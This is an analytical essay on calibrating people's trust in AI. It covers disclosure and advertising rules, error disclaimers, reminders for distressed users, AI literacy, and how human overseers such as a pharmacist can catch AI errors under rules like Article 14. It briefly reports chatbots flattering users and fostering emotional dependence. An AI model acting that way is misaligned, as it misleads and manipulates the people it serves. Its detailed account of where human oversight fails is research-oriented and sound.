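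The EU has a comparable ban. According to the European Commission, the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and applies alongside Article 50. A company that properly labels its chatbot as AI can therefore still break the law by exaggerating what the chatbot can do.

Rules on what companies can claim about an AI fit the experimental evidence better than notices disclosing that it is an AI, since the labels "basic" and "advanced" changed how far students followed an AI. These rules also target false claims directly, so customers don't have to notice, read or remember anything.

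The main weakness of enforcing advertising rules is delay. Some of DoNotPay's customers had subscribed more than three years before the order became final, and a letter to them could not undo any documents they had already filed. The rules also do little to stop customers from misapplying true averages, for example by relying on a figure for ordinary contracts when theirs is unusual.

### Warning people about errors

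The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" appears below both right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to decide which ones to reject. It can make people more cautious about every answer or prompt them to check.

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points, the user rejects nine more right answers and one more wrong answer. If she looks up every answer she rejects, she does ten extra searches to catch one more error. That would be worthwhile for drug doses but probably not for film release dates. If she ignores the answers she rejects, she loses nine more correct answers to avoid one more mistake.

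More detailed warnings can reduce trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to one of five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer. The other four first read cards about the risks of language models, which were either general or specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce errors. These participants had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate its importance and say whether they already knew the information. Everyone then viewed the same five prewritten chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

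People who saw the cards trusted language models less for health information than people who saw only the disclaimer, by 0.45 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the first group would report less trust than one from the second about 62% of the time. With roughly 100 people in the disclaimer group and 400 in the others, the margin of error is about 0.22 standard deviations, so the effect could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.67. Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones.

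The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, but overall they did not. Compared with the disclaimer alone, the cards raised confidence among people who did better on a two-question test of AI literacy and lowered it among people who were less inclined to think analytically. The cards reduced trust more among people with lower literacy but did not change their confidence. A warning may therefore leave the people who know least about AI more suspicious of it without helping them decide when to rely on it.

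The experiment measured attitudes and did not ask participants to accept or reject an answer, so lower trust could mean better calibration or a new reluctance to use good information. Both sides of the comparison included a warning, so the experiment shows that long, specific warnings have a larger effect than a generic one, but not whether the generic one has any effect. Although the researchers did not tell participants the purpose of the study, people who had just spent several minutes rating the importance of AI's risks may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

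Studies that measured reliance suggest that warnings can affect it. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment in which a language model gave people wrong advice on law school admission questions and numerical estimates. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain wording and leaving out the direct answer. Zhou and colleagues summarise research on these three methods and conclude that they can reduce overreliance, but that the effects vary between tasks and users. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied less on a language model that expressed uncertainty.

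A chatbot that expresses uncertainty mostly when it is wrong helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, which a general disclaimer does not do. If it sounds equally uncertain about every answer, its warnings work like a general disclaimer.

Where the warning appears may matter less than companies hope, but the evidence is thin. In a survey for *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.12, 3.23, 3.40 and 3.26, and the differences were not significant. People gave an average rating of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings seem to be a poor measure of what disclaimers do.

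Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can increase trust by making an AI seem honest. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence. This is plausible, since people often trust an adviser who admits doubts, but a few comments can't show how often disclaimers have this effect.

Warnings also fail when people see them but keep the belief, as many participants did in the drone simulation and the AutonoDrive experiment. Kloft and colleagues' warning about a sham AI worked better when people had to answer questions about it. A company could ask similar questions before someone first uses a medical chatbot, but few people would put up with a quiz before every conversation.

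### Reminders for lonely or distressed users

In the experiments above, people saw a warning once, or a few times within minutes. California and China require reminders at intervals of hours, so a user may see the same reminder hundreds of times. The European Commission recognises that people may stop noticing such messages, which designers call "banner blindness", and advises providers to adapt notices to the context. A reminder every three hours might help for a week and then go unnoticed. Only a study lasting months could show how quickly that happens.

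Reminders could also do harm. For example, a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might already know that it is software, so he would learn nothing from a message that it isn't human. The message may remind him that nobody else is listening and make him feel lonelier. If it appears just after he has mentioned suicide, he may close the app before the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line.

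Defenders of reminders can reply that not all users are like the widower. People in distress sometimes lose track of what they are talking to, and some of the Claude users described earlier had come to treat the chatbot as a divine authority. A reminder can also interrupt a session that has gone on too long. California's reminder for minors tells them that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break.

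The two sides disagree more about the content and timing of reminders than about reminders in general. A message that suggests calling a friend could interrupt the widower's evening without dwelling on what the chatbot is. Lawmakers have already taken some steps in this direction. California requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The state added another law in September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it will limit how long minors can talk to chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. China requires providers to produce calming replies for users in extreme distress and to contact a guardian or emergency contact if a life is in danger.

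In the health experiment, information about risks changed people's preferences between a chatbot and a search engine for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional company. People who want company may not care much whether a chatbot gets its facts right. However, the participants were recruited online, and few may have depended on a chatbot. To find out whether reminders hurt lonely users, researchers would have to assign consenting users of a companion app to different messages or none, then track their loneliness, their time on the app and their contact with other people.

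### Restricting humanlike behaviour

China goes beyond requiring notices and regulates how chatbots behave. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must not cater excessively to users, encourage emotional dependence or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also must not design services to replace real social contact or offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Authorities can order a company to stop a service, but the maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health.

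These rules apply to behaviour that occurs in every reply, so users can't learn to ignore them as they can a banner. The experiment with a warm chatbot and Claude's flattering agreement with some users also provide some evidence that this behaviour matters.

The Chinese rules cover only services that provide continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools. The warm chatbot in the experiment answered factual questions, so the rules probably wouldn't cover a product like it. California's law has a similar gap, because it excludes bots that companies use only for customer service or productivity. Both governments wrote their rules mainly to prevent emotional dependence, and neither does much about people accepting false information from a friendly assistant at work.

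A ban on excessive flattery is also harder to enforce than a required label. An inspector can see at once whether a label is there, but to identify excessive flattery she would have to know whether a user's claims were right and judge how much agreement they deserved.

### AI literacy and the demand for AI

Article 4 of the AI Act is meant to improve people's knowledge of AI rather than add notices to products. It originally required providers, and organisations that use AI, to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff as far as they could. The EU weakened this in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they needn't guarantee any particular level.

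*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that organisations don't need certificates, standard courses or special officers to meet their AI literacy duty. It recommends that they keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone suffers harm. The literacy duty covers employees and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf, such as contractors. It doesn't cover customers, so the people most likely to be impressed by an advertisement that describes AI as magical may never receive any training.

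Companies that sell AI may have a reason not to educate customers about it. In an article for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully, Longoni and Appel write that education "may inadvertently dampen adoption" by reducing people's awe. They suggest that companies emphasise magic to less knowledgeable customers, and transparency and accuracy to professionals and experts. Companies that followed this advice would give less information to the customers who need it most. The researchers also warn that customers with low AI literacy may overestimate what AI can do, and they call for clear messages about its limits.

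How much demand a company would lose depends on what it sells. If the links in Tully and colleagues' study of two lists of tasks were causal, a course that taught people enough to answer five more literacy questions correctly would change their preference for AI as follows:

5 × (−0.12) = −0.6 points for humanlike tasks

5 × 0.08 = +0.4 points for other tasks

Both figures are on a scale from 1 to 7. A company that sells AI poetry or companionship would have a reason to keep its customers uninformed, while one that sells fact-checking software would have a reason to educate them. A real course might have a much smaller effect, since those links are only correlations.

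Before receiving any detailed information about risks, participants in Zhou's health experiment with a poorer understanding of language models trusted them more, whereas Tully and colleagues found that people with lower AI literacy rated AI as less capable. However, Zhou's participants rated their trust after reading fluent answers about health, while Tully's judged in the abstract whether AI could compose a song or fly a plane. People may doubt that AI can do impressive things and still believe a specific answer it gives them.

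Governments have a milder version of the same conflict. The AI Act aims both to promote the uptake of AI and to protect people's health, safety and rights. If better-informed citizens use AI less for some purposes, officials who measure success by the number of users will count that as a loss, even if the abandoned uses were bad ones.

### The wording of laws and contracts

Some critics want public bodies to change how they write about AI. Brookings recommends operational language, which describes what a system does in testable terms. An agency would write that systems "classify", "score" or "rank", and would use "decide" only for people and institutions. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a named contractor uses a face-matching algorithm from a named developer, with defined thresholds. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US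 advocacy group, recommend similar changes to everyday speech, such as replacing "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs".

Both argue, in part, that humanlike language leads people to give too much weight to AI output. The experiments on how AI is described offer little support for this, since humanlike wording had little or no effect on people's choices, opinions or agreement with an AI's answers. Brookings groups "framing and design" together when it warns of overtrust, but the evidence that design has an effect is somewhat stronger. A law banning companies from writing that their chatbot "understands" customers would probably protect very few people from the chatbot's errors.

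Supporters of operational language can fairly argue that years of exposure might have a larger effect. That possibility justifies longer studies, but it isn't evidence that the wording does harm.

Their argument about accountability is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what readers feel. If a law lets people appeal when "an AI makes a decision" about their benefits, an agency could reply that its software only produced a score and that a clerk made the decision by pressing a button. That defence fails if the law instead lets people appeal whenever an agency uses a score to refuse a benefit. Hou and colleagues' results on whom ordinary readers blame don't weaken this argument, because a court has to apply the words of the statute.

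Operational language is also useful in contracts. Brookings contrasts a specification that asks for a system to "see an apple" with one that sets out the image conditions, the performance threshold and the tolerance for error. The second gives a supplier less to dispute, because both sides can check whether its camera identified, for example, 970 of 1,000 apples.

Advertising can mislead without describing AI as human or magical. A company can claim that its software "detects fraud with 99% accuracy" without having tested it. Even a true figure can mislead, because if only 1% of payments are fraudulent, a system that never flags any payment is 99% accurate. An agency buying the software would need to ask what share of frauds it misses and what share of honest payments it flags. Those two rates would also give the employees who review its alerts a realistic idea of how often to expect a mistake.

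## Calibrating the trust of people who oversee AI

An overseer's job is to find an AI's mistakes, while a consumer who asks a chatbot a question just wants an answer. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft dosage instructions, and a pharmacist checks each draft before a patient sees it. Nearly all of the drafts are right, she has about a minute for each, and she can reject a draft or stop the system. Her trust matters most when a draft is wrong.

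*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring (noticing that something is wrong) and intervention (doing something about it). According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are usually either experts in the subject, like the pharmacist, or people trained to spot AI failures. The paper cites four requirements for effective oversight: power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. For example, a pharmacist at the end of a twelve-hour shift may meet every requirement except self-control.

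### Article 14 and the limits of awareness

The EU's AI Act sets rules for overseeing high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

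The pharmacist could learn the definition of automation bias from a training slide, which a provider might use to try to meet the awareness requirement, and still not know which of today's drafts is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably carry out the oversight such policies require. In research that Green cites, automation bias persisted even after people received training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

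Green also argues that oversight rules give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will review its output, then blame that person when something goes wrong. For example, Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. An organisation can therefore describe a system as superior to justify buying it and more modestly to defend it, and the reviewer hears both descriptions.

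Green's evidence mostly predates today's chatbots and is not all negative. In one study, child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily address this requirement. An inspector can check that a system has a stop button, but not whether a tired reviewer will press it at the right time.

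### Why reliability makes checking harder

Suppose the hospital's AI writes 1,000 drafts and gets 20 of them wrong. A pharmacist who catches 70% of errors misses 6. If her threshold shifts so that she catches only 40%, she misses 12, and twice as many patients receive the wrong instructions even though the AI is no worse than before. Her threshold might shift because a brochure calls the AI more accurate than any pharmacist, or because she has spent weeks seeing almost nothing but correct drafts.

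The table also includes her errors on right drafts. It assumes that she rejects 5% of right drafts when she is strict, and that she is equally good at telling right drafts from wrong ones in both cases.

| | Strict threshold | Relaxed threshold | Accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Right drafts rejected, out of 980 | 49 | 8 | 0 |
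| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 945 | 980 | 980 |

The pharmacist gets a larger share of decisions right when she relaxes, but she still does no better than someone who never reads a draft. A hospital that tracked only this share would reward her for checking less.

The table also suggests why reviewers relax. When the pharmacist is strict, she rejects 63 drafts, and 49 of those, nearly four out of five, are fine. The colleagues who have to deal with her mistaken objections will probably complain. If the AI became more reliable, an even larger share of her objections would be mistaken.

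The best threshold depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for it, which is simpler if we count only costs:

β = (right drafts ÷ wrong drafts) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

The pharmacist should reject a draft when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a wrong draft as for a right one. The first ratio is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. Her strict threshold is best if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a needless rejection, and her relaxed threshold is best if it does about 3 times as much. A wrong dose can kill, while a needless rejection usually wastes a few minutes, so even her strict threshold is probably too lenient.

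People often miss things that are rare, even when they know how rare they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, although the researchers had told them the percentage beforehand. The students weren't checking AI output, but people who do also have to search for a few bad cases among many good ones.

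Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three pharmacists each catch 40% of errors and the majority decides, they catch fewer errors together than one would alone:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.35

Article 14's rule for biometric matches avoids this problem because either of the two reviewers can block a match. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of false matches would together catch 64% if their mistakes were unrelated. The real gain would probably be smaller because, as Epping and colleagues point out, rarity biases people in the same direction, so they tend to miss the same cases.

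### Success on a single try

An overseer's expectations also depend on how she has seen the system perform. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models each answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group.

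A leading model therefore failed at least once on about one group in seven. The failures came more from inconsistency than from inability, since each of the five models could solve every group when given several tries. One right answer shows that a model can answer a question correctly, but an overseer needs to know whether it always will. Claims that AI outperforms experts usually describe its best performance, which reveals little about how often it fails at simple tasks.

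These percentages don't apply directly to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a pharmacist who reads plain text might see fewer failures.

Her own spot checks could still mislead her. If 2% of drafts are wrong, she has a 36% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 50. A clean sample is also compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

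People don't seem to adjust their reliance on AI very precisely, even when they see its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents each time it succeeded.

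Participants' average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If they had cared only about money and expected the success rate they had just seen to continue, they would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. They undervalued the best tool most, and their bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected winnings fell by 20. They may have bid less partly because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted their own ability.

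The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = .16). An overseer should still take easy errors seriously, because they show that she can't find the AI's mistakes by checking only the cases that look difficult. However, the bids measured willingness to use the tool, not skill at spotting its errors.

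### Teaching people where a model fails

An intervention can help overseers by making them stricter or by making them better at telling right output from wrong. If it only makes them stricter, they will also reject more right answers. Researchers therefore need to count the right answers overseers reject as well as the wrong ones, but few do.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of a language model. Before and after the lesson, participants looked at 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use the AI for each. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating when the model would fail, but the results varied by subject:

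| Subject | Accuracy before lesson | Accuracy after lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a lesson to questions it didn't fit. Each person saw only a few questions per subject, so the individual figures are rough. The study also had no comparison group, and participants saw the same questions twice, which could explain some of the improvement.

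In an earlier experiment, the same lessons did not increase the number of questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is probably wrong and still be unable to answer the question herself. This inability matters less for an overseer, who can reject a doubtful draft or pass it to a colleague. But neither experiment measured how many wrong answers people caught or how many right ones they rejected.

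Such lessons may become less useful as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was wrong at least a third of the time on five topics, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one such topic, which accounted for 11%. The rest of its errors were spread over topics where it was usually right, so a trainee who had memorised its weak topic would not expect most of its mistakes. Two older models can't establish a trend, but if the pattern continued, it would be a serious problem for training that relies on lists of known failures.

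Reviewers can also learn from errors during their work. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues had 290 people classify blood cells for prize money. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Participants also classified images that came with feedback, mixed in with the unlabelled ones, and either 20% or 50% of these showed cancerous cells. People who saw more cancerous cells in the feedback images missed fewer in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. In the groups where 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of healthy ones.

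The feedback therefore seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for flagging an error. That is still useful when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. A hospital could plant drafts with known errors in the pharmacist's queue, tell her immediately which ones she missed, and block all the planted drafts from reaching patients.

### Asking for a judgment first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Liu and colleagues warn that such methods take more effort and can also lead people to reject good advice.

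In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. Recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present, by 0.19 standard deviations without an explanation and by 0.34 with one. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those who worked alone.

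For someone who wrongly saw a theme in 10% of cases, a threshold shift of 0.34 would raise that share to about 17%. An analyst with the same shift would accept more false matches between suspects and evidence. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. But people who worked alone had been reluctant to say the theme was present, so the recommendations may have corrected excessive caution as much as they introduced a bias.

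Asking people questions about the AI's work can also reduce overreliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. In separate interviews, people considered "what if" questions more helpful, although these were less effective in the experiment. Employers who choose a checking method because reviewers like it may therefore choose a less effective one.

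People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing a response, with links to sources, from an AI called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show how many more right answers they would have abandoned if they had seen CORA's answer immediately.

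### Signs of uncertainty and task-specific figures

Expressed uncertainty helps overseers, as it helps consumers, only if a model tends to express it when its answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people take a language model's unhedged statements as confident, and they suggest that models should convey uncertainty in words or scores. However, Liu and colleagues report that the uncertainty models express often matches their mistakes poorly.

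Suppose the dosage AI marks 50 of its 1,000 drafts as uncertain. The pharmacist catches 90% of the errors in the marked drafts, but she relaxes on the others and catches 40%. If the marked drafts contain 12 of the 20 errors, she catches about 14 in total, as many as when she was strict with every draft. If the AI marks drafts at random, the marked drafts will contain only about one error, and she will catch 8 or 9 in total. That is hardly better than if she had relaxed on every draft, and she will have less reason to notice the problem.

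Chanda and colleagues' data can be used to measure how well a lack of supporting sources warns of a wrong answer. Three physicians judged, by majority vote, whether CORA's sources supported its answers to 192 questions. CORA was right on 93% of the answers with at least one supporting source and on 66% of those without. These figures imply that CORA gave 24 wrong answers, 11 of which appeared to have support. A reviewer who rejected every unsupported answer would have caught 13 of the 24 errors (54%) and wrongly rejected 25 of the 168 right answers (15%).

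An AI's errors are most dangerous when they appear to have support. When CORA gave a wrong answer to physicians who had already answered correctly, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported CORA's answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly vary the sources, so physicians whom CORA had already persuaded might have judged its sources more generously. Still, a citation helps an overseer only if it really supports the answer, and checking that takes time. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

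Reliability figures for particular tasks could direct attention in the same way. "Right 98% of the time" gives the pharmacist no reason to check one draft more carefully than another, and may lead her to relax. Suppose 900 of the drafts are for ordinary prescriptions and contain 5 errors, while the other 100 are for small children and contain 15. If she knew the two error rates, about 0.6% and 15%, she could check the children's drafts more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. None of the experiments above tested whether figures like these help overseers catch more errors, and the results for blood cells suggest that people told about a very low error rate might catch fewer.

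### Do professionals do better?

Many experiments on overreliance use members of the public, who may know little about the task and have little at stake, but professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. The advice led experts to switch sides in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected an error in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38.

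The 38 harmful changes make up about 7% of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Counted in the same way, the dermatology physicians' 17 harmful changes make up about 2% of their 736 answers. The physicians' rate of 35% (17 in 48) has a different denominator, so it can't be compared directly with the 7%.

Under time pressure, the pathology experts did not abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon one, their estimates seemed to be further from the truth. Counting wrong decisions would not reveal this difference. The researchers had too few cases for a proper statistical test, so they could only describe the pattern.

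Randomized medical trials have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI second opinions, describes an earlier 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and the AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone. In another experiment, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

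In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required. The researchers conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

How often the AI makes errors in an experiment may matter as much as who takes part. CORA was wrong on about one question in eight, which would be alarming in a hospital system. An expert who sees an error every hour has more reason to stay alert than one who sees one every month, so experiments with frequent errors may overstate how well professionals would oversee AI at work.

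None of these studies of professionals randomly varied the description of the AI. The students who followed an "advanced" AI further than a "basic" one were judging their own interview performance, not working as reviewers. A sales pitch might affect an experienced pharmacist less than a consumer, because she can compare it with the drafts she sees. But it might affect her more, because she sees so few errors that could contradict it.

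### The cost of too little trust

An overseer who trusts too little can do as much harm as one who trusts too much. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. CORA was right on 87.5% of the questions that three physicians rated, while physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time across the whole study. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that physicians lost some of the benefit by rejecting good advice.

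Similar harms occur outside medicine. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which led to more people in jail. Overrides can also add bias, since judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

How often people agree with a reliable algorithm is a poor test of whether they are really overseeing it, though some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that they aren't. If an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and a hospital expects its pharmacist to reject 100 of the drafts, at least 80 of those rejections would be mistaken.

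Careful checking also takes time. Benk and Miller's participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they were given a simple recommendation. Over 1,000 decisions, that is about 13.5 hours instead of 8. The extra time is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm, and a hospital might prevent more harm by using that time to check the riskiest drafts.

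Overseers can also do harm by stopping a system. If the pharmacist shuts down the AI because of one odd draft, patients may wait hours for their medicine. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts refusing or cancelling work that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with whoever is responsible for the decision. An overseer who can easily ask for a second opinion doesn't have to either accept a doubtful draft or stop everything.

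### What a trust measure for overseers should record

A useful measure of the pharmacist's trust would compare her expectations with the system's record, and then compare both with her decisions. It should include:

- how many errors she expects in the next 100 drafts of a particular kind, and how many there are
- the share of errors she catches and the share of right drafts she rejects, separately for each kind of task
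- how serious the missed errors are
- how long she spends on each draft, and whether she accepts, corrects, rejects or refers it
- her own answer before she sees the AI's, for at least a sample of cases

The first item measures calibration separately for each kind of draft, because she may overtrust the system on drafts for small children even if her expectation for ordinary prescriptions is accurate.

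The hospital would need a large sample of errors to measure what share the pharmacist catches. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90%. To reduce the margin of error to 5 percentage points, the hospital would need about 320 errors. If 2% of drafts contain an error, it would take 16,000 drafts to get that many, and someone would have to check all of them to find the errors she missed.

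Planting known errors makes the measurement much quicker, but if the hospital plants so many that one draft in five is wrong, the pharmacist may become more alert than she would be in normal work. The hospital could instead plant a few errors each week over several months and combine the results for all its pharmacists. Computer logs could help between tests. Liu and colleagues suggest using behaviour such as copying text without editing it to decide when to intervene, so that careful reviewers aren't constantly interrupted.

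Such records would also provide evidence of whether oversight works, which inspecting a stop button can't do. Green proposes that before government agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify any form of human oversight with evidence that it works, and obtain public approval. An agency could supply that evidence by publishing the share of planted errors its overseers caught and the share of correct outputs they rejected.

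The same records could show whether framing affects overseers. A hospital could randomly give half its pharmacists training materials that call the AI more accurate than experts, and the other half plain materials with the same error figures. If the first group caught 40% of the planted errors and the second caught 70%, and the first group also rejected fewer correct drafts, the description would have made the first group more lenient.
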